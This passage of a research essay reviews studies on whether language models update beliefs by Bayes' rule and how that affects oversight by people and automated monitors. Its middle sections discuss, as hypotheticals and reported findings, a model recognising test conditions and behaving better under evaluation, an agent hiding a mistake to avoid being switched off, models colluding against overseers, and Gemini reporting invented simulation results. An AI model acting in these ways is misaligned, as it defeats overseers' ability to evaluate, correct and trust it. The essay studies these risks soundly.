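*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people judge what a language model can do. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people revise their estimates after seeing an answer. They compare this to judging another person's expertise. For example, someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may expect it to manage elementary mathematics,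 but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and gathered 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. These changes were predictable from the text of the questions. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted them better than larger and newer models.

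When these expectations don't match a model's real abilities, a more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users correctly see that the first is good only for arithmetic, they will ask it only arithmetic questions and it will make no mistakes. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics, and ask it equal numbers of questions on the three subjects, it will get a third of them wrong. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models of the time. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because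 a few good answers had made people overconfident.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may fail on different tasks. The study still shows that people expect a language model's abilities to be related in the way a person's are, and that they use the model badly when this expectation is wrong. But those expectations were about competence, and a participant who could predict which questions a model would get right might have no idea how much a new email would change the model's estimate.

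In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined how quickly people correct their expectations of an AI. They asked 240 adults in the United States to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten items in each task. For every item, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers used scripted answers instead of a working AI, and made them right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

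Biswas and colleagues calculated how far each person's belief should move by first asking what that person would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 60% and says they would move to 64% or 54% is treating their starting belief as if it were based on nine earlier observations. Bayes' rule then fixes the size of every later step. Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the rule required (0.47 to 0.49 in the alternative analyses). After ten answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person in this example should on average have reached 76%, but at the measured rate would have reached only 68%. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and the resulting errors in the benchmark lower the measured ratio.

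Participants also carried beliefs between unrelated tasks. Each 10 points of confidence in the AI at the end of one task added about 3 points to their starting estimate for the next. This could mislead someone overseeing a model whose updating varies by topic. For example, a clerk who has learned how the model responds to evidence about invoices may expect the same response to evidence about contracts.

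Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on an AI according to how good they believe it is, regardless of how well it actually performs. In an analysis that included both beliefs about the AI and self-confidence, a 10-point rise in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating to it by about a fifth, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh.

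These two experiments make it plausible that people apply habits from dealing with other people to AI, and that they are slow to correct a wrong impression. Neither had participants predict how a language model would revise a belief. Repeating Agranov and Detkova's experiment with a language model in place of the other person could test this directly.

### Whose predictions fail

If people expect others to under-react, a model that under-reacts may suit them quite well. Suppose an observer expects updates to be k times as large as Bayes' rule requires. The error formula for an observer who assumes Bayes' rule then needs only one change, k in place of 1:

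(s − k)² × M + σ²

As before, s is the model's slope, M reflects the strength of the evidence and σ is the size of the noise. Nobody has measured k for people predicting language models, so take 0.5 as an illustration. For M = 4 and σ = 0.5, the errors are:

| | Model with a slope of 0.48 | Model with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer who expects a slope of 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Observer who expects a slope of 1 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

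Imran and colleagues measured the slope of 0.48 for a Qwen 2.5 model. The observer who expects under-reaction predicts that model's behavior almost as accurately as its noise allows. Retraining the model to follow Bayes' rule exactly would make this observer's errors five times as large.

Expecting the same response to weak and strong evidence causes a different problem. In an extreme case, a clerk might forecast that the invoice model's credence will go from 0.30 to 0.63 after any suspicious fact. A Bayesian model would go to 0.46 after a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, and to 0.90 after one with a likelihood ratio of 20. The clerk would think the model had underreacted in the first case and overreacted in the second, even though both responses were correct.

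Noise, by contrast, adds the same amount to every observer's error, whatever slope they expect. The argument that non-Bayesian updating makes a model harder to oversee is therefore strongest for models that update erratically. If a model departs from Bayes' rule consistently, the argument's strength depends on whether the observer expects that kind of departure.

Observers can also protect themselves by assuming that an agent is less reliable. In the second maze experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go. In the model that best fitted these participants' judgements, the alien was much less reliable than in the first experiment, perhaps because of this remark or because the task was harder. As a result, each move had less effect on what participants inferred about the alien's goal. Similarly, a clerk who thinks the invoice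 model is erratic will seldom be surprised by it, but will also learn less from a sudden rise in its credence.

The distinction between observers also resolves an apparent contradiction in Sobotka and colleagues' paper. They argue that models become less predictable when they depart from Bayes' rule, yet they end by calling the vulnerabilities they found "systematic, predictable, and currently unmitigated". Both claims can be true, because an opponent who has studied a model can predict errors that an overseer who assumes Bayesian updating would not expect.

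Their example is a model that retains the first and last moves of a repeated game better than the middle ones. An opponent could cooperate at first to make a good impression, cheat in the middle, and cooperate again towards the end. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model released in 2024, recovered the opponent's first and latest moves most easily, which makes the strategy plausible but doesn't establish that an opponent would profit from it. If the strategy does work, the overseer is worse off than if the model were simply noisy, because noise would hinder the opponent too.

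### Automated overseers

This argument depends on human habits, so it applies much less to an automated monitor. A developer can fit a monitor to records of how a particular model has updated, without assuming a slope of 1. The only remaining error is then the noise, provided that the monitor has enough data and the model keeps behaving as it did. The monitor doesn't need to resemble the model or be as capable. BERT's success in predicting people's changes of mind is encouraging, although predicting people is a different task.

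A fitted monitor has no relevant records for a new model or an unfamiliar topic, so it may have to use Bayes' rule instead. Many monitors are general-purpose language models that developers have instructed, but not specially trained, to watch another model. Their predictions may reflect patterns learned from human writing, which could include people's tendency to underestimate how much beliefs will move.

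Imran and colleagues suggest that coherent agents can predict each other more easily. If this holds for language models, it would help oversight when one model monitors another, but it could equally help two models collude against their overseers.

Even with a good monitor, a person often makes the final decision. If the monitor forecasts that the invoice model will barely react to a forged document, the clerk still has to believe the forecast. Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that the clerk would be slow to learn how reliable the monitor is.

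### When better updating makes oversight harder

A model that follows Bayes' rule more closely might become easier to predict without becoming easier to oversee in every respect. Imran and colleagues expect more coherent models to be easier to steer and better at understanding people, which should make it easier to give the models information and explain complex goals to them. But a model that uses evidence well will do so even when its overseers would rather it ignored the evidence.

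Signs of a test are one such kind of evidence. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.05 that it is being tested, then encounters five independent clues, such as an implausibly tidy set of files. Each clue is twice as common in tests as in real use. Together they multiply the odds by 32, so a Bayesian's credence would rise to 0.63, while a model with a slope of 0.5 would reach only 0.23. If the model behaves better when it has a higher credence that it is being tested, the evaluator will get a more misleading result from the Bayesian. A fitted observer may also predict the model's behavior in real use less accurately, because it learned from records of tests, where the model may update differently.

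This advantage comes specifically from under-reaction. A model that over-reacts, with a slope of 2, would reach a credence of 0.98, and would also often suspect a test when there was none. Good updating cannot help a model detect a test that looks exactly like real use, because every clue would have a likelihood ratio of 1. But a more coherent model can pick up subtler differences, so evaluators have to imitate real use more closely.

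Imran and colleagues point out that a model with coherent preferences as well as Bayesian beliefs may act like an expected utility maximizer, an agent that always chooses the action with the best expected result by its own standards. Such an agent might also resist correction. Suppose it cares only about finishing its work, and has made a mistake. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its overseer will switch it off if it reports the mistake, and a 5% chance if it hides the mistake. Reporting gives it a 70% chance of finishing and hiding gives it 95%, so it hides the mistake. It would do this even without any desire to survive, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Better beliefs would make it more dangerous, because it would judge more accurately when it could get away with hiding things.

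However, accurate beliefs do not determine what an agent wants. An honest auditor and an embezzler may hold the same belief about how likely a payment is to attract attention, and act on it in opposite ways. The danger in the example comes from the agent's goal, which gives no weight to the overseer's wishes. If the agent instead wanted to do what its overseer would approve of, an attempt to stop it would be strong evidence that it was doing something wrong. It would accept correction more readily if it updated well than if it under-reacted to that evidence.

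Imran and colleagues' results don't show how likely their warning is to come true. They tested only models that had initial training on text and no later training as assistants, and they did not measure the models' preferences or whether they resisted correction. Their warning applies only if a model also has coherent preferences that conflict with human ones. To act on those preferences, the model would also need a reliable link between its beliefs and actions, which Sobotka and colleagues found to be weak in the models they examined.

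A predictable model can still be unsafe. If a model always approves invoices under $500 without checking them, anyone who knows this can predict its decisions on them. An overseer could respond by sending small invoices to a human, but a dishonest supplier could exploit the pattern by splitting one large false invoice into many small ones. Predictability improves oversight only if the overseer learns of the pattern in time and has the power to act on it.

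## How closely updates follow Bayes' rule

Researchers can check a model against Bayes' rule using likelihoods from the model itself, which tests self-consistency, or from a problem designed to have only one right posterior, which tests correctness.

A model can pass the self-consistency test and fail the accuracy test, or the reverse. In the invoice example, the changed bank details have a likelihood ratio of 6 according to company records. Suppose the model estimates the ratio at only 2. Starting from a credence of 0.30, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.46 with the model's ratio and 0.72 with the ratio from the records. The model therefore can't be both self-consistent, which requires moving to 0.46, and accurate, which requires moving to 0.72.

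A clerk who forecasts the model's answers from company records needs the model to be correct, while a developer who has already asked the model for its likelihoods only needs its answers to be consistent with them.

### Measuring self-consistency with the BCC

Imran and colleagues designed the BCC to test self-consistency. Here is how one comparison works, using their favourite-author example with invented probabilities:

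1. The model reads an opening remark about literature and then "My favourite author is". It gives "Jane Austen" a probability of 0.02 and "William Shakespeare" 0.05. The log of their ratio is −0.92.
2. In a separate run, the speaker first mentions preferring social observers. The probabilities are now 0.03 and 0.04, and the log of their ratio is −0.29. The observed update is the difference, 0.63.
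3. In two more runs, the speaker names a favourite author first, and the researchers read off the probability of the words "social observers". It is 3 in a million after Austen and 1 in a million after Shakespeare. The log of this ratio, 1.10, is the expected update.

The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many such comparisons. Imran and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the test material in ten categories. Each category has at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks. Five candidates make ten pairs, so each category provides at least 600 comparisons. The full set has 6,460.

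The results, published in July 2025, cover pre-trained models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The models answered immediately, and the researchers read their credences from token probabilities. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. In the Pythia family, it tended to rise during training, but the trend was not statistically significant.

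The table shows two models from each family. The last two columns use the slope-and-noise model from earlier to compare two observers with someone who always forecasts no change. If s is the slope, the Bayes-assuming observer's error is (1 + BCC² × (1 − 2s) / s²) times the error of forecasting no change, and the fitted observer's error is (1 − BCC²) times the error of forecasting no change.

| Model | BCC | Update slope | Updates in the expected direction | Relative error, Bayes-assuming observer | Relative error, fitted observer |
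|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% | 2.12 | 0.65 |
| Pythia, 0.2 billion | 0.505 | 0.340 | 63.7% | 1.71 | 0.74 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Falcon 3, 1.7 billion | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% | 2.66 | 0.65 |
| Falcon 3, 10.3 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% | 2.13 | 0.53 |
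| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% | 1.09 | 0.45 |

Every slope is below one half, so for all ten models, using Bayes' rule to forecast the size of updates is less accurate than forecasting no change. The difference is only 9% for the largest Qwen model. Bayes' rule is more useful for forecasting their direction, which it gets right about three times out of four for the larger models.

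These comparisons keep the earlier assumptions about the noise and the average update. They also assume the observer knows the model's own likelihoods, which an outsider would rarely know. The slopes come from pre-trained models, but most people use models that have had further training.

### Under-reaction or noisy likelihoods?

Errors in the expected updates flatten the slope, so these models may under-react less than the table suggests. The BCC limits how much of the flattening such errors can explain, because independent errors in the likelihoods multiply the slope and the squared correlation by the same factor. For the largest Qwen model, the measured squared correlation is 0.55. Without errors it could be at most 1, so the factor is at least 0.55. The measured slope is 0.48, so the true slope is at most 0.48 / 0.55, or about 0.87.

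The same calculation gives upper limits between 0.74 and 0.93 for seven of the other models. It gives no useful limit for the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, because their BCCs are too low. So if the errors are independent, eight of the ten models do under-react, but perhaps only mildly. An observer who must use the same noisy likelihoods will still see the measured slope.

Imran and colleagues don't know why all the models under-react. They suspect it is related to the evidence being much less probable than the candidate answers, since the slope was lower for less probable evidence. The length of the evidence could explain this. A candidate answer has at most three tokens, but the evidence ranges from "subtle irony" to sentences of about forty words. The probability of a long sentence is the product of many token probabilities. Small preferences about wording that have nothing to do with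 Austen or Shakespeare can therefore add up to a large expected update, while no similar effect would inflate the observed update.

### Why an earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

In an earlier version of the same study, Imran and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models were less coherent. They measured coherence with the Bayesian Coherence Error, the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates, instead of the BCC.

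The two measures disagree because the error grows with M, the mean squared expected update, and M is larger for models that make more confident predictions. An observer who assumes the model follows Bayes' rule makes the same error. Suppose a small model has a slope of 0.30, a BCC of 0.60 and an M of 1, while a large model has a slope of 0.45, a BCC of 0.74 and an M of 4. The large model is closer to Bayes' rule in both slope and BCC, but its error is 1.88, compared with 0.65 for the small model. Dividing each error by M reverses the order, giving 0.47 for the large model and 0.65 for the small one.

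The researchers had first offered other explanations, including the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. This could matter because the test compares the probability of an author given a taste with the probability of the taste given the author. But the researchers point out in the later version that the reversal curse should have lowered the BCC too.

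The choice of measure also changed what the study implied for safety. Imran and colleagues first suggested that persistent incoherence might make models less likely to act as expected utility maximizers, which would reduce some risks but make the models harder to interpret. The later version reversed this view and gave the warning described earlier.

Both results can be true, and both matter for predictability. Larger models' updates follow the evidence more closely but are also bigger, so an observer who assumes they follow Bayes' rule makes larger absolute errors in predicting them.

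### Self-consistency in stated probabilities

Chat models can simply state their probabilities. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, with written reasoning before each answer. For 51 pairs of related events, they asked separately for P(A), P(B), P(A | B) and P(B | A). Bayes' rule requires that

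P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

They measured a violation as the square root of the difference between the two sides, and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. If the invoice model had the right prior and likelihoods but moved to only 0.50, the two sides would be 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, giving a violation of 0.23, just over the threshold.

GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated Bayes' rule in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%, a difference of only five cases out of 51. Their average violations were 0.28 and 0.25. GPT-4 improved far more on simpler checks. For example, on whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, strong violations fell from 52.6% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10.9% with GPT-4. Prompting GPT-4 to consider the opposite question lowered this to 2.9%, but did not help with Bayes' rule.

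Imran and colleagues suggest that this null result, like their own earlier one, came from using an error measure. A forecaster that answered 50% to everything would have no violations, but it would also pass the check on opposites, where GPT-4 did improve. Confidence alone therefore doesn't explain why only the Bayes' rule check showed so little progress. The two studies also differ in that one used the token probabilities of pre-trained models and the other used the stated probabilities of chat models.

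Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. They then told it that one of them had recently performed surgery, and asked again. In the same conversation, they also asked what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

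Both models' posteriors were close to the ones their own answers implied, but this was an easy test. In at least 99% of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery, so the correct posterior was 100% whatever the prior. The order of the questions still mattered. Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 trials where it had already stated the likelihoods, but its median posterior was 95% when it had to give the posterior before the likelihoods.

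The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another result, that the models judged a person harshly for drawing the same conclusion they had drawn themselves. A model that updates well might therefore be poor at judging whether someone else has updated well.

### When self-consistency makes answers worse

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. For each, it measures an "information processing gap", which is how far the model's update departs from what Bayes' rule requires given the model's own probabilities. Some ways produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The same model can therefore look Bayesian or not depending on how a researcher has it process the evidence.

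The rules of thumb often gave better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately. The invoice model has this problem, because it assigns a likelihood ratio of 2 when the true ratio is 6. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would move it to 0.46. A rule of thumb that moved it to 0.65 would be inconsistent with its own likelihoods but closer to the correct 0.72. Making this model self-consistent without first correcting its likelihoods would therefore make it worse at checking invoices.

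Following Bayes' rule more closely could still make the model easier to predict, but only for an observer who knew its likelihoods. A clerk working from company records would find its updates further from what the records imply.

### Testing both on the same models

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) uses two games, one to test self-consistency and one to test correctness. In both, a model gathers evidence step by step to identify something hidden. The researchers tested five open models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4 from 2024, and two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 from 2026. They also tested the three 2026 models with reasoning switched on.

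The self-consistency test uses the game Twenty Questions. The model keeps a list of animals that might be the answer, starting with equal credence in each. In separate prompts, it plays each animal and gives the probability of a "yes" or "no" to every question asked so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual answers gives the posterior implied by the model's own likelihoods. The test compares this posterior with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fits all the answers.

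For example, suppose the model thinks the three answers it received had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 if the animal is an otter, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 if it is a seal. The products are 0.65 and 0.27. If these are the only two animals left and they started out equally likely, the model's credence in the otter should be 0.71. A model that judged both animals to fit the answers equally well would be inconsistent with its own probabilities, whether or not those probabilities were accurate.

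The game departs from strict Bayesian updating in one respect. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability can never gain any, but the model adds new candidates during play because nobody can list every animal at the start.

The correctness test, ProteinWorld, uses fictional proteins so that the model can't rely on anything it learned in training. The model reads each protein's name and the exact distribution of each of its attributes. It then receives experimental results and has to say how probable each protein is. The main runs used eight proteins, eight attributes and up to six experiments. Because the model was given the prior, the likelihoods and the evidence, every step had one right answer.

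Filbry and colleagues measure the distance between the correct posterior p and the model's posterior q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over hypotheses of p × log(p / q)

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is very large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that still has a real chance of being true, which the researchers consider a worse mistake in science than keeping a wrong hypothesis for too long. They raise any model probability below one in a million to one in a million, because a probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite.

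### Without reasoning

None of the five models updated accurately when it had to answer immediately. In both games, their answers diverged greatly from the Bayesian posterior after only a few experiments.

The newer models updated too little, as an example from a smaller world with four proteins shows. The four were equally probable until an experiment gave a reading of −1.47. The correct posterior was then 0.967 for one protein, 0.033 for another and almost nothing for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave the leading pair 0.643 and 0.357, a KL divergence of 0.32. It ranked the pair correctly and was right to dismiss the other two proteins, but its log odds between the pair moved by 0.59 instead of 3.4, about a sixth of the correct update.

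Here, an observer using Bayes' rule could have predicted which protein the model would favour, but would have been wrong about whether its credence would pass 0.90.

The older models did much worse. In ProteinWorld, their answers were hardly better than random guesses.

These errors also made later evidence less informative, because the researchers' software used each model's beliefs to choose the question or experiment expected to be most informative. The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. For every model in both games, non-Bayesian updating reduced final success by at least 30%, measured as the gap between the probabilities that the model and the ideal agent placed on the right answer. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final accuracy was close to zero.

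### With reasoning and code

Reasoning improved the results in both games. In the four-protein example, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. It picked out the relevant means and variances, calculated the likelihood of the reading for each protein, and applied Bayes' rule. In the full runs of this version, the three reasoning models had divergences close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. Models also tended to spend thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already correct.

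In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly self-consistent for up to ten questions. Reasoning may explain only part of this, because the researchers measured the models' beliefs from token probabilities without reasoning and from stated probabilities with it. The ProteinWorld comparison doesn't have this problem, since the models stated their probabilities in both conditions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods. The attributes depend on each other in nonlinear ways, and the experiments measure noisy mixtures of them. The practical way to estimate the likelihoods is to simulate each protein many times and count how often it produces the observed results. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on this version, with and without the ability to run code. The table gives the model's posteriors in one four-protein example,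 with KL divergences calculated from the probabilities shown.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

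With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that the problem needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but described doing so and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes and wrongly ruled out two of the proteins. With code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation, and the small remaining difference is about what random sampling would produce. Across all runs, its performance with code matched the ideal agent's.

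Gemini's invented simulation shows that overseers can miss an error even when they read a model's reasoning. The summary of its reasoning named the right method and set the problem up correctly, so a clerk with no statistical training would have had little reason to doubt the result. But Gemini gave one protein 85% when the correct figure was 26%. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximations.

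Some developers have avoided these problems by using external software to do the updating. BED-LLM, a system for playing Twenty Questions, takes only the likelihood of each answer from the model and combines the likelihoods itself. Filbry and colleagues found that current reasoning models did about as well without it.

None of these models was among the strongest available in October 2026, so newer models may not make the same mistakes when they answer without reasoning. Newer models can probably still do what these models did correctly, since even medium-sized open models could calculate the simpler posteriors.

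The ProteinWorld prompt contains every likelihood, but a model that is assessing an invoice and reads an email from the supplier has to estimate the likelihoods itself. The reasoning that lets it apply Bayes' rule correctly doesn't guarantee that those estimates are right.

### Evidence that arrives over many turns

In ProteinWorld, each message gives the model all the results so far, but in a conversation, evidence usually arrives a little at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle evidence that arrives gradually. It used seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all trained as assistants, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered immediately by choosing a letter, and the researchers inferred their beliefs from the probabilities they assigned to the letters.

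The simplest task was to predict the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the Bayesian probability of heads is

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 16/22, or 0.73, that the next flip is heads after 15 heads in 20 flips. Over 100 flips, the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

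The smaller models' mistake may lie in their priors. A model with a fairly strong prior that the coin is fair, equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, would correctly give (50 + 15) / (100 + 20), or 0.54, after the same 20 flips. It would appear to under-react even though it updated perfectly. *BayesBench* can't distinguish a strong prior from faulty updating because it assumes a particular prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most of the deviations it found in coin flipping to miscalibrated priors rather than faulty updates. Overshooting is harder to explain this way, since the model's prior would have to favor heavily biased coins.

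The overshooting also contrasts with the under-reaction that Imran and colleagues found in pre-trained models from the same two families. The studies differ in the models' training, the task and the source of the likelihoods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast. Whatever the cause, an observer could not safely use a slope from one study to forecast results in the other.

How the evidence was divided into messages also affected accuracy. When Qwen 2.5 3B received one flip per message, its predictions were 26 percentage points from the Bayesian answer on average. The error fell to 15 points with ten flips per message and was 18 points with all 100 flips in one message. The differences between receiving evidence all at once and over many turns were smaller in larger models.

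In the second task, a model saw 50 film ratings by a user who belonged to one of four types. It had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues scored both by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, scaled here from 0 to 100. The distance for the user's type fell from 61 in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

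Larger models were therefore better at inferring the user's type, but their predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Poor use of the inferred type may be only part of the reason. The Bayesian calculation used how each type rates every film, whereas the models were given only average ratings, and none for the film in question. A model that made confident predictions without this information would be further from the Bayesian answer than one that spread its probability evenly.

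The other two tasks used realistic conversations, for which nobody can calculate an exact posterior. In one, the models judged whether a Reddit poster was at fault in a social conflict, and in the other, they judged how urgently a patient needed care. Five of the seven models gave the correct urgency 5 to 17 percentage points less probability when they talked with a simulated patient than when they only read the same facts. In the Reddit task, the models sided more with the poster when they talked with a simulated version of that person. Taking part in a conversation can therefore change how a model responds to the same evidence.

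### One conversation or several

Updates only make sense if the credences before and after the evidence belong to one coherent set of beliefs. Filbry and colleagues tested this coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Their bets test credences at a single time, whereas the auditor's bets described earlier test a plan for updating.

The researchers used 30 groups of questions about future events to check whether probabilities followed three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one. An event should be no more probable than a broader event that includes it. The same event should have the same probability however the question is worded.

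Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate conversation, it gave a 55% chance that the winner would not be a Democrat. A bookmaker who sold the model a bet paying $100 on each outcome at these prices would collect $105 and pay out $100. The model also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026 than to Russia controlling at least 70%.

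When the models answered each question in a new conversation, violation rates exceeded 50% for nearly every combination of model and type of inconsistency. When they answered each group of related questions in the same conversation, Gemini was inconsistent in only 10% of groups, and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without reasoning, also improved markedly.

These rates count every inconsistency equally, however small. The models' answers were also partly random, so some would probably have differed between conversations even with identical questions. Fluri and colleagues found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the violations in their older models, but they counted only large discrepancies.

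Some of the inconsistencies were large enough to hide a real update. In one conversation, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In another, it gave an 88% chance that China would not, which implies a 12% chance that it would. The difference is 1.37 in log odds, about three quarters of the effect that the changed bank details should have on the invoice model. A clerk who asked about an invoice in one conversation, and again in another after a new email arrived, could not be sure that the email had caused the change in the model's probability.

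Reasoning does not remove this problem, since Gemini and Gemma are both reasoning models. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, similarly reports that step-by-step reasoning made models' confidence estimates more useful but did not make them coherent. Models were less confident on logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common ways of improving calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy on average) did not reduce these violations.

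Studies of self-consistency differ in whether they ask for probabilities in one conversation or several. Imran and colleagues obtained every prior, likelihood and posterior in a separate conversation, and Fluri and colleagues also asked their questions separately. This separation may explain some of the inconsistency both groups found. Vitali and Banaji asked for everything in the same conversation and found posteriors close to those implied by the stated priors and likelihoods.

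Whether a model follows Bayes' rule therefore depends heavily on how people use it. Gemma 4 31B can make a sixth of the correct update when it answers immediately and the full correct update when it reasons first. It can also be almost perfectly coherent within one conversation but incoherent across two separate ones. A fitted observer who measured its slope without reasoning would badly underestimate its updates with reasoning. Assuming Bayes' rule would have predicted those updates well, at least on simple problems with known likelihoods.

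The difference between conversations is a particular problem for overseers, because they often question a model separately from its work. A developer might open a new conversation and ask how the invoice model would respond to changed bank details. The answer could be reasonable but still a poor guide to what the model will do when it is checking invoices. Asking in the working conversation avoids this problem, but the answer then becomes part of the text from which the model computes its later credences. Claude's posteriors in the hospital example depended on whether it had already stated its likelihoods, so answering an overseer's questions may change how a model updates.

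## Whether updates can be foreseen from the starting belief

Checking the size of an update requires likelihoods, which nobody can supply for many of the questions people ask language models, such as whether a government will fall this year. He et al. instead test the martingale property, under which a model's starting credence should not predict how that credence will change on average. For each question, they need only the model's credence before and after the update. They don't need to know what the evidence was, how strong it was or what the right answer is, so they can also test moral disputes and other questions with no agreed answer.

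### The Martingale Score

The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line fitted to changes in credence plotted against starting credences:

score = Σ (prior − mean prior) × (change − mean change) / Σ (prior − mean prior)²

Suppose the invoice model gives these credences in fraud before and after it reads four files:

| Invoice | Prior | Posterior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
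| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The mean prior is 0.50 and the mean change is zero. The numerator is 0.030 − 0.005 + 0 + 0.015 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.20, so the score is 0.20. On average, a prior 10 percentage points higher goes with a change 2 percentage points higher. Invoice B doesn't fit this pattern, and four invoices are far too few to establish it.

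He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards the side the model already leaned to. The slope alone doesn't quite establish this tendency. If every credence fell, but the high ones fell by less, the score would be positive even though no high credence had risen. The score can also be zero when updates are predictable, as it would be if the model raised every credence by 10 points.

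### Entrenchment in written reasoning

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from three domains. In forecasting, the models judged events listed on the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. In ChangeMyView, they considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. In paper review, they decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model under three conditions: no system prompt, a prompt to think critically, and a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for what it already believed.

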